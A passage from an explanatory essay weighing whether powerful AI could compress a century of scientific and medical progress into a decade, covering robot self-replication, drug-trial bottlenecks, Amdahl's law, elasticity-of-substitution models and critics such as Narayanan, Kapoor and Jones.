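The one-year figure comes from two estimates. The first notes that American manufacturers' yearly output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so they could double their buildings and equipment in about two years if they made nothing else. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night, doing $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would be expensive, which lengthens the estimate to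 between one and two years, but replacing the human thinking that now goes into making robots could halve that.

Robots also get cheaper as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the robot population will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months, so there would be about 500 times as many robots after just over five years. Eventually the doubling time might fall to days or weeks. They think this is possible because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The last stage would use machines built on the scale of atoms, because small things are quicker to build.

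Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar starting speed from data on what industries buy from one another. If labour were free, an economy that reproduced itself could double about once a year, even with heavy regulation, according to Forethought, which also published Davidson and Hadshar's work. A reader who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The one-year estimate from American manufacturing has a similar limitation, since it shows how fast factories could multiply if robots could run them, but not when robots will be able to.

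They could not do so in 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person" but added that robots were improving rapidly. Robot hardware can already do very delicate work. With a human at the controls, one surgical robot can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside. AI cannot yet control robots that well across many tasks.

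This is harder to learn than office work because, as Davidson and Hadshar note, data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Robots would also have to be very reliable to build other robots, since that takes a long series of tasks. If each of fifty steps succeeded 95% of the time and nobody corrected the failures, the whole series would succeed about once in 13 attempts.

In biology, more robots would mainly increase throughput, the number of experiments laboratories complete each year. They would do much less to reduce latency, the time one experiment takes from start to result. A thousand robotic laboratories could test a thousand times as many drugs on mice, but the mice would still age at the same rate.

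### Doing with fewer experiments

If experiments stay slow, a smarter AI could still save time by needing fewer of them. If each discovery took one nine-month round of experiments instead of four, the AI could make 13 discoveries one after another in a decade instead of three. This would undermine Amodei's case against a hundredfold speed-up, which relies on a minimum number of rounds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes the boldest version of this argument in *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, a civilization with far more geniuses than ours works out the physics of another universe from a few images it receives from there. Yudkowsky thinks humans extract only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He claims a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading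 theory.

Better reasoning can sometimes make up for a lack of new data. Albert Einstein arrived at general relativity in 1915 with very little new data, and the theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Better reasoning can also get more out of each experiment. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 blood samples carries an infection, and a laboratory has a perfect test that also works on mixtures of samples. Testing the samples one at a time could take 999 tests, but the laboratory could find the infected sample in at most ten by testing a mixture of half the remaining samples each time.

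Ten tests are enough if the laboratory numbers the samples in binary, using ten digits, each zero or one. The first test mixes all the samples whose first digit is one, the second mixes those whose second digit is one, and so on. Together, the results give the number of the infected sample, and the laboratory can run all ten tests at once.

But cleverness could not reduce the number of tests to nine. Each test has two possible results, so nine tests can tell apart at most 512 samples. A similar limit applies to scientific theories. An experiment can help to choose between two theories only if they predict different results. If every result so far fits both, even a better reasoner cannot tell which is true. It might bet on the simpler one, as Einstein might have.

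Yudkowsky's own qualification allows for this. Thinking of general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple would take great imagination, but the frames would fit Newton's theory just as well.

In particle physics, decades can pass between an idea and its confirmation. In 1964, Peter Higgs and other theorists proposed the particle now named after him, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found it in 2012. They could not have confirmed it by reasoning alone, because they needed an accelerator powerful enough to produce it.

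Chaotic systems are a harder test, because a reasoner can know their laws perfectly and still be unable to forecast far ahead. A superintelligence could sometimes avoid this problem by controlling a system instead of predicting it, much as a pacemaker corrects a heartbeat without forecasting future beats, though it would still need to measure the system while doing so.

Some problems in biology can be solved with existing data, while others require new data. AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins from existing data, but nobody could have confirmed the purpose of CRISPR until someone sequenced the right viruses.

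The long-term effects of a new drug may be the hardest case. A superintelligence could learn a great deal from similar drugs and from simulations of the body, and it might reject most dangerous molecules before anyone took them. But suppose everything known about a drug still leaves open whether it is safe or causes cancer in one patient in a thousand after eight years. To find out, doctors would have to give it to thousands of people and wait, unless someone discovered an earlier warning sign.

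## The case for much slower change

Few people who expect slow change claim that superhuman intelligence would add nothing to science. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who have made the fullest case for slow change, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. They also think that AI could leave science worse off in the meantime.

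### Methods, applications and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They call AI "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

Their prediction separates methods, applications and adoption. A method is something a model can do, such as writing code. An application is a product that uses the method, such as a code editor with AI in it. Adoption begins when people use the product for simple things, like making a small app for themselves. In his slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds a later stage, adaptation, and gives extremely personalized software as an example.

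Each of these has its own speed limit. Researchers can test a new method on a computer and improve it within months. An application takes longer, because it has to work reliably for people who don't understand it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption in those areas lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulators change slowly. They also warn that exam scores measure only methods. A model's passing score on a medical exam may reflect broad medical knowledge, but it is weak evidence that a hospital would find the model useful.

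Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* makes a similar objection to Amodei's argument. It cites the "productivity paradox", in which companies bought computers for years before economists could see much effect on productivity.

On this view, an AI that could design excellent drugs in 2027 might not change how most drug companies and hospitals work until the late 2040s. But hospitals can use what AI discovers without adopting AI themselves, since a doctor can prescribe a pill without knowing how it was designed. Amodei's forecast of ten major discoveries a year requires only that enough laboratories adopt AI to make them, and these might be a small fraction of the world's total. Slow adoption therefore counts more against his hopes for economic growth than against his forecast for discoveries.

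*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. An AI able to manage projects might redesign a factory around itself, which an electric motor could not do. It could also turn new methods into products much faster than people do, but it would have less influence over adoption, since people would still decide whether to trust it.

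Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anything like Amodei's powerful AI is coming in the foreseeable future. That is a reason to think the decade he describes will start late or never, but it doesn't show that progress would be slow once that decade began.

### More papers without more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* starts from what they call the "production-progress paradox". The number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. The seven countries that spend the most on research and development quadrupled that spending between 2000 and 2021. Yet they say progress has been constant or has slowed by any available measure. If progress was constant, the average paper in 2015 contributed a five-hundredth as much as the average paper in 1900.

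Nobody can measure progress directly, so they rely on several indirect signs:

- Park and colleagues looked for "disruptive" papers, which later authors cite without also citing the earlier work behind them. These papers make up a shrinking share of the total, and the number of breakthroughs has stayed roughly level.
- Milojevic counted the unique phrases in the titles of papers, as a sign of new ideas. The count rose until the early 2000s and has since fallen.
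- Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, though science had far more people and money by then.
- Clancy found that 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old. By 2015 the figure was 50%.
- Bloom and colleagues compared the number of researchers with improvements in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy. In each case, progress per researcher had fallen.

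All these measures have flaws. The test for disruptive papers does not classify the AlphaFold paper as disruptive, and Nobel committees may have become slower to recognize good work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the evidence is much clearer for a fall in progress relative to resources than for a fall in total progress.

The paradox's implications for AI depend on its cause. One explanation is that scientists have already found the easy ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this in their model and still predict centuries of progress in a decade, because AI research effort grows much faster than human research effort ever has. If they are right about the cause, the paradox is no reason to expect disappointing progress from AI.

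Narayanan and Kapoor think the explanation is at best partly right, because new tools and new fields keep producing new easy ideas. Some people thought physics was nearly complete in the 1890s, just before it went through a revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to the possibility that science has slowed because scientists publish too much. A researcher who reads 200 papers a year sees a tenth of a field that publishes 2,000, but only a hundredth of one that publishes 20,000. Chu and Evans found that researchers in crowded fields keep their attention on papers that are already famous, so new ideas have less chance of being noticed. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for publishing many papers, which encourages safe projects. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Peter Higgs said that a modern university would not have thought him productive enough to hire.

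If this is the cause, an AI that helps people write papers would make the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is slowing the traffic.

A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post that shares the essay, objected that it discusses AI "very much like the LLMs of July 2025", while AI leaders are talking about something very different. The objection is a good one against this argument, which treats human attention as the bottleneck. Amodei's virtual biologists could read every paper in their field, and they would have no careers to protect by choosing safe projects.

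But more ideas would then compete for laboratory time, and whether that matters depends on how easily labs can test them. The company Divergence Labs is looking for a drug that strips IgE, a molecule that triggers allergic reactions, off immune cells. Long Yue reports in the Chinese news article *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that Anthropic's model Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs for the project in roughly a month, almost on its own. Early screening found 20 that could strip IgE from the cells, three of them better than the standard drug. The huge number of mostly useless designs did no harm, because a quick laboratory test could pick out the good ones.

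No such test exists for a theory of what causes Alzheimer's. If AI produced a thousand plausible theories, researchers would need good judgement to decide which deserved years of experiments. METR found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for it were useful, which is a reason to doubt that the models have this judgement yet.

### Narrower questions and unreliable answers

The same tools may also lead scientists towards the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, a submission to two US senators, cite a study by Hao and colleagues. In the first version, from 2024, scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers than their peers, received three times as many citations and became team leaders four years earlier. But in the six fields the study covered, research that used AI shifted towards problems with plenty of data and away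 from new questions and theories.

The final version appeared in Nature in 2026. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* cautions that AI use is only correlated with the career benefits. Ambitious scientists may have been the first to try AI, and they might have done well without it.

The pull towards existing data should weaken if AI can run experiments and collect its own. The millions of copies Amodei describes create a different risk. Copies of one model may all judge the same ideas promising, which is a reason not to count them as millions of independent scientists. For example, researchers' first guesses about the purpose of CRISPR were wrong. If a million copies had all preferred the same wrong guess, they would have found the right answer no sooner than a single copy. Companies could reduce this risk by using several different models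 or by telling some copies to pursue unpopular ideas.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about errors. They collected more than 600 papers, across 30 fields, that made serious mistakes in using machine learning. One common mistake is to train a model on data later used to test it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Roberts and colleagues reviewed over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

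Most of these were mistakes by people using tools they didn't understand, and an AI better than the best scientists should make far fewer. Until such an AI exists, people have to catch the errors. *AI in scientific publishing* (Science, July 2026) reports that careful human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

Their last worry is that AI may predict well without explaining anything. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the planets' movements using a model with the Earth at the centre. Whenever an observation didn't fit, they added another small circle to a planet's path. They could not have learned from better predictions alone that the planets go round the Sun, because both models were about equally accurate. AI might similarly help biologists improve the predictions of a wrong theory.

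Doctors can often treat a disease without knowing why the treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works. Understanding matters more when no existing drug works even a little, as with many brain diseases. Amodei's powerful AI would by definition be able to develop theories as well as fit data, so this worry applies mainly to the pattern-finding models that scientists use now.

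### Permission, money and paperwork

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Amodei credits with raising the sceptical view, expects human institutions to absorb most of the gain from AI. This objection would apply even to an AI that could plan and direct a whole research programme, because it would still need money from a funder, samples from a hospital and approval from an ethics committee. If every scientist had such an AI, funders might receive ten times as many good proposals but have no more money to give and no more people to read them.

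The time AI could save therefore depends partly on how much control people give it. The table follows an imaginary study of patients' cells through four arrangements. The durations, in months, are invented, based on the assumptions that an AI thinks and writes instantly and that better planning halves the time spent on experiments.

| Step | Today | AI analyses data | AI directs the study | AI also has its own budget and shares results immediately |
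|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the grant application | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the funder to decide | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Recruit patients and collect samples | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Grow cells and run experiments | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Analyse the results and write the paper | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a journal to publish it | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 30 | 24 | 9 |

Using AI as a tool for analysis makes the study 1.2 times as fast. Putting the AI in charge makes it 1.5 times as fast, and also giving it money and a way to bypass journals makes it four times as fast. People could decide to make that last change, which brings the largest gain, without any improvement in the AI. Even then, the study takes nine months, nearly all of it spent on work with patients and cells.

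Private companies can already make that decision, because they pay for their own research and don't have to wait for a journal before acting on a result. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced partnerships with six organizations that develop medicines, as well as the company's own drug programmes. The results come from a company that sells the model, but they give some idea of which delays AI can remove.

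Some of those delays turn out to consist of mental work that AI can speed up. At one of the partners, Enveda, manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on paperwork, according to Long. In a test on 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed. It cut the reviewers' time from more than 25 hours to under three. If AI cut all the paperwork of the worst-affected chemists by the same proportion, they could do about three times as much chemistry. Claude also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that would normally take people about three months, though the regulator still has to read it.

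Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, whose founder and only employee was working on two rare childhood muscle diseases. Claude helped arrange contracts, deliveries and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. One treatment went from an idea to tests in mice in less than 18 months, with encouraging first results. Claude's role was much closer to that of Amodei's virtual biologist than to that of a data analysis tool, and the case suggests that one person with AI can do the administrative work of a small company.

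Even so, Anthropic says human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest. If they took seven years, the treatment would be ready in late 2035, although trials for rare diseases can be shorter.

### Doctors and drug companies respond

Many of the people who responded to Amodei's "relics of the past" forecast in the November 2026 video objected to the date. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). The cardiologist Eric Topol also called it impossible, though he said he was very optimistic about what AI could do for health. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects Topol's post on X and many others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the promise about mental illness "absolute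 fantasy".

The main argument against a decade-long timescale is that human trials take too long. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026), MIT Technology Review said on 4 December that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing and that no algorithm can skip those years. The magazine concluded that curing humanity's ills within a decade was impossible.

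If testing takes seven years, a drug that entered human trials before November 2029 could still finish by Amodei's deadline of November 2036. But AI would have about three years to find treatments for four huge groups of diseases, and nearly all of those treatments would have to work. Doctors would then have almost no time to get them to patients. One X user looked at the 20 most recently approved drugs and found a median of ten years from the first human test to approval. At that pace, a drug would have to be in trials already to meet the deadline.

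Better planning by AI would not answer this objection. The objection is very strong against the November forecast but weaker against the 2024 one, which counts time only from the arrival of powerful AI and allows for some cancers to persist. Anthropic's founders were also more careful in their letter to the same investors, where they wrote that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" major diseases.

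Other critics disagreed with Amodei about how much AI can do. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the forecast was unlikely to come true, though it would be "amazing" if it did, because "the map of biology is still largely a blank page" and proof from randomized human trials takes the longest. He expected AI to bring "steady and incremental" progress.

The lack of data is a problem for an AI that can only analyse what already exists. Rich Law, another critic whom Marcus quotes, said data exist for under 1% of biology, though it isn't clear how anyone could measure that. The thesis assumes an AI that runs experiments to collect the missing data, so a lack of data today doesn't refute it. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because those experiments take laboratory time. AI could collect data from cells in dishes quickly by running experiments in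 parallel, but data on how a disease develops over 20 years in a human brain would take far longer.

Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, disputed the goal as well as the date. He thought turning advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV, was more realistic than curing it. This could save most of the lives that a cure would, but cancer would still exist.

MIT Technology Review also noted that the technology industry has never built a successful drug company. Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery spinout, raised $5 billion in November but had not begun human trials. A drug company also needs factories, regulatory experts and thousands of salespeople. Investors therefore have good reason to doubt that Anthropic will become a great drug company, but this is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will speed up drug development, because established drug companies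 can use it too.

Pfizer already uses AI to draft documents and summarize thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs. Its chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told the magazine that AI was "creeping into everything we are doing every day", but that drug development "isn't solved in a day by AI".

In a June interview (Haelle, 2026, *Chris Boshoff*), Boshoff called the state of American science "extraordinary—and accelerating". He also said that today's medical breakthroughs grew out of basic research that was often decades old. He described people at Pfizer using AI as an assistant, so his account is weak evidence about what a virtual biologist could do.

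In the near term, Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs that succeed in late-stage trials, Newsroom America reports, and Boshoff says AI is gradually helping. Doubling that number would be a major achievement for a drug company, but Amodei's forecast requires major discoveries to come at least ten times as often.

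## How much a slow step holds back the whole

A tenfold speed-up leaves very little room for steps that stay slow. If AI cut nine-tenths of a project's time to nothing, the last tenth would still take as long as before, so the project would finish only ten times sooner. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967. Amdahl's law also describes research in which each step has to wait for the one before:

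S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes. If s is very large, p/s is close to zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). For the whole project to go ten times faster, the part AI can't speed up must therefore take less than 10% of the original time. If that part took exactly 10% and AI did the other 90% a hundred times faster, the whole project would go 9.2 times faster.

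Suppose a drug programme lasts 12 years, seven of them spent on human testing. If AI did everything else instantly, the programme would still take seven years, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. A cleverer AI could not improve on this without shortening the testing. For a tenfold gain, the whole programme would have to take 1.2 years, leaving at most about 14 months for human testing.

Amdahl's law gives strong reason to doubt that any particular disease could be cured ten times faster, but it assumes a job of fixed size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people who get bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. Drug companies could do the same. If they ran a thousand programmes at once, they would still wait seven years for the first result, but would then get a thousand together.

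### One after another or side by side

Amdahl's law limits how quickly one project can finish (its latency), but running more projects at once still raises throughput. Whether a century of medical progress can fit into a decade depends on how much of that progress can come from running more projects.

Suppose one cycle of discovery and testing takes seven years. If each cycle has to build on the last, a century has room for about 14. Fitting 14 cycles into ten years would mean finishing each in about eight and a half months. But if the same progress needs only four cycles in succession, with many projects running side by side, each cycle can take two and a half years.

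The table shows how these assumptions lead to the three positions on how fast medicine will change. The figures are only illustrative.

| Assumption | Successive cycles | Length of each cycle | Time for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoveries form long chains, and AI saves only two years per cycle | 14 | 5 years | 70 years |
| Most discoveries are independent, and cycles get much shorter | 4 | 2.5 years | 10 years |
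| Most discoveries are independent, and AI can predict most results | 4 | 6 months | 2 years |

People who agree about how intelligent AI will be could still disagree about which row is right. Someone who expects 14 successive cycles can also arrive at Amodei's decade, but only if they believe each cycle will take less than nine months.

Completing the same number of projects in fewer cycles would require running more of them at once. If 100 teams each complete 14 projects in a century, they complete 1,400. Completing 1,400 in four cycles would take 350 teams, with enough laboratories and patients for all of them.

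Running attempts in parallel helps most when success depends largely on luck. Suppose a treatment has a 10% chance of working. A company that tests one treatment at a time, for seven years each, would need ten attempts on average, or 70 years, to find one that works. If it tested 22 at once, it would have a 90% chance of at least one success after seven years. This assumes that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. If all 22 treatments relied on the same mistaken theory, they would probably all fail, and the company would have to start another seven-year cycle.

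Amodei expects new drugs to need "a few tries" and thinks each try could take about a year from start to finish. At that pace, ten tries in a row would fit in a decade, which is more than his forecast requires, but only one would fit if each took seven years.

A long series of steps delays only the results that depend on completing it. AI might bring most of a century's vaccines and cancer drugs within ten years but not a treatment for ageing, if that treatment required several long studies, one after another. Whether this counted as a compressed century would depend on how important people considered the missing treatment.

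### How far thinking can replace other work

Extra thinking can sometimes reduce the amount of slow work, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. For example, pooling blood samples cuts the number of tests a laboratory needs.

Economists measure this kind of flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which describes how easily people can replace one input with another. If an input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they cannot substitute at all, as when every plane needs exactly one pilot. The higher σ is, the less a shortage of one input matters.

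The standard formula, with two inputs of equal weight, is:

Y = [½ I^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is research output per year, I is intelligence, and X is everything else, such as laboratories and patients. Suppose I, X and Y all start at 1, and AI then increases I while X stays fixed. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term containing I shrinks towards zero as I grows. As I grows without limit, only the term for X remains, and output approaches a cap of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level.

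| σ | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With a million times | With unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 88 | 512 |

Small disagreements about σ can produce all three positions. At 0.5, even a superintelligence could only double the pace of research. At 0.77, it could just reach the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects, and at 0.9 it could far exceed that. The results differ much less with only ten times the intelligence, so it may be hard to infer the eventual limit from early gains from AI.

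Amdahl's law is the special case where σ is 0.5. If a project spends half its time on thinking, making the thinking instant doubles the project's speed, which is the cap in the table. A higher σ means thinking can also replace some of the slow work.

The equal weights are arbitrary. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the cap for any weights as (1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ)), where c is the share of spending that goes to the input AI makes unlimited. If thinking accounts for two-thirds of the cost of research, unlimited thinking multiplies output by 1.6 at σ = 0.3, by 3 at 0.5 and by 27 at 0.75. For a tenfold gain at σ = 0.3, thinking would have to account for 99.5% of the cost.

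The cap rises in proportion to the other input. At σ = 0.7, unlimited intelligence with twice as many laboratories would give ten times the output instead of five. The robots that Davidson and Hadshar expect could therefore matter as much as extra intelligence. But if the scarce input is the time a tumour takes to grow back, more laboratories would not supply more of it.

People can also move to the work that AI cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this shift in AI research, with σ at 0.61. If AI could do half the tasks without limit, output would roughly triple if human researchers kept their existing tasks, and rise about sixfold if they all moved to the other half. In biology, scientists freed from data analysis could likewise run more experiments, though each would take as long as before.

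### Estimates of σ

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) comes closest to measuring σ for research as a whole. It estimates an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between researchers and research capital, which includes equipment such as computers and telescopes, using American data from 1968 to 2019. With equal weights on the two inputs, the cap would be between 5 and 16 times present output. Amodei's tenfold figure falls inside this range, so the estimate neither supports nor rules out his forecast.

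It is also an imperfect guide to what AI could do. Growiec and colleagues count new patent applications as research output, and they had to construct their measure of capital from figures for research investment. The researchers in their study do manual work as well as thinking. A virtual biologist would greatly increase the amount of thinking but would still need a person or a robot to handle the cells.

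AI research may be limited by the computing power needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found in one model that researchers' work could readily replace computing power. In another model, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, σ was close to zero. If σ were exactly zero, even unlimited thinking would add nothing without more computing power. The two models gave opposite answers, and the data on computing power and wages were limited.

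For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti use a much lower figure, 0.3. They cite a review of many studies in which the elasticity between capital and labour averages 0.3, and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines.

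Computers are their most striking evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their money on it. Instead, as computing power became abundant and other things limited output, computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%.

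The comparison with intelligence is only partial, because for most of that period more transistors could not make a computer write a grant application or choose an experiment. Powerful AI could do both, so it would take over tasks that people still had to do. That would increase its share of the work even if σ stayed low.

All these studies also rely on modest changes in the mix of people and equipment. Using one value of σ to predict the effect of a millionfold increase in intelligence assumes that substitution stays equally easy. Substitution might get harder, because scientists would use up the easy ways to avoid experiments first, or it might get easier if a superintelligence found new ones.

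### What economists conclude about growth

Economists have used the same reasoning to ask whether AI could make the economy grow explosively. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) starts from a pattern William Baumol described in 1967. Industries that become more productive, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth may then depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites evidence from Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson that such uneven innovation has slowed American productivity growth.

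Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the argument to research too. If AI automates most of the work of producing ideas, the remaining work may still limit growth. But they accept that growth could become explosive if AI automated all the work in research and production.

Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits output. In their model, unlimited free software would raise American GDP by only about 2% at σ = 0.5, since software makes up about 2% of the economy. If AI did half of all human work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 20% at σ = 0.3 but would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

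They also simulate the future, with automation producing new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In this second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. No real economy could have infinite income, but the result shows how abruptly the model's limits on growth disappear once machines can do every task.

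These dates don't directly test Amodei's forecast, because the simulations start from today's economy and let automation spread gradually, while his forecast starts only once AI can do any remote worker's job better than a person. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) similarly criticizes the speed of automation. In the version of the simulations it discusses, the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, whereas it predicts at least 30%.

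Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can do enormous calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will not accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Amodei's definition of powerful AI already includes choosing hypotheses, so the remaining weak links would be mostly physical or institutional.

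Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find very large gains more plausible. They distinguish a permanent rise in the growth rate from a one-off rise in output, after which growth returns to normal, and argue that partial automation could produce a very large one-off rise despite serious bottlenecks. This distinction helps Amodei, because his forecast needs only one decade in which medicine advances by a century, and progress could then slow down again.

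Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that σ would have to be below about one-third to block massive increases in output. They consider values that low implausible, citing estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just below the threshold. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether estimates for capital and labour can be used for the elasticity between tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to their views of weak links.

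A bottleneck that AI keeps reducing matters less than a permanent one. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion for AI research, but adds the condition that the computing power needed to run AI must also fall fast enough. Otherwise a fixed supply of computing power is spread too thinly over the newly automated tasks.

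The research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to let people explore such disagreements. It links a model of how computing power improves AI to models of automation and economic growth, and includes the cost of adjusting to rapid investment. An interactive version lets users choose their own assumptions. The model cannot establish which assumptions are true, so it is most useful for finding out which ones a forecast depends on.

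### How much progress a century contains

The tenfold figure also depends on what counts as a century of progress. Research by humans has been getting harder, so another hundred years of it might bring less progress than the last hundred did.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares American productivity growth with the amount of research behind it. Since the 1930s, research effort rose 23-fold while the rate of productivity growth fell by almost half. Progress per unit of research therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Because progress is measured as percentage growth, a fixed number of researchers would have to produce ever larger absolute gains to keep this ratio constant.

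Medicine shows a similar pattern, though the size of the fall depends on the measure. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, but the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. In cancer research, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. When Bloom and colleagues counted all cancer publications, not just trials, productivity hardly fell after 1975. It rose until the mid-1980s, which suggests that a field can get easier before it gets harder.

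Their model gives a rough estimate of the speedup Amodei's prediction requires. For the American economy, each 1% advance in technology makes further advances about 3.4% harder. If technology now advances 1.5% a year and the number of researchers stays fixed, the next century will bring only about 35 years of progress at today's pace. To match that in a decade, AI would need to make progress only 3.5 times as fast as people do now.

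Matching a hundred years of progress at today's pace would be much harder, requiring 3,200 years' worth of today's research effort in the same model, or 320 times today's effort throughout the decade. This is more than MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions imply, because ideas get harder to find more quickly in this model. The ten-million-fold growth in AI research effort that they expect would still be far more than enough, as long as thinking can replace the other things research needs.

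Amodei asks what human biologists "would have achieved" in the next 50 to 100 years, without saying how many biologists there would be. At the recent pace, some of his predictions would take more than a century. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% reduction he thinks possible would take 148 years.

His prediction about lifespan is a much bigger stretch. He reasons that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so another century of progress could double it again. But much of that increase came from preventing deaths in childhood, which cannot be repeated. Bloom and colleagues found that American life expectancy had risen by only 1.8 years per decade since 1950. At that pace, a century would add 18 years, and doubling a life expectancy of 75 would take more than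 four centuries.

Growiec and colleagues dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. They measure research output by new patent applications and find that output per researcher has risen by about 1% a year. They think research is short of equipment, because scientists need increasingly sophisticated tools to make discoveries. However, patent counts may exaggerate progress, since companies may have become more willing to patent minor inventions.

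If ideas are harder to find, AI could make up for it with a vast increase in thinking, but if the explanation is scarce equipment, AI would also have to build better laboratories.

### Doing without the slow step

The main reply to all these limits is Amodei's argument that AI could eventually redesign research to avoid the slow step.

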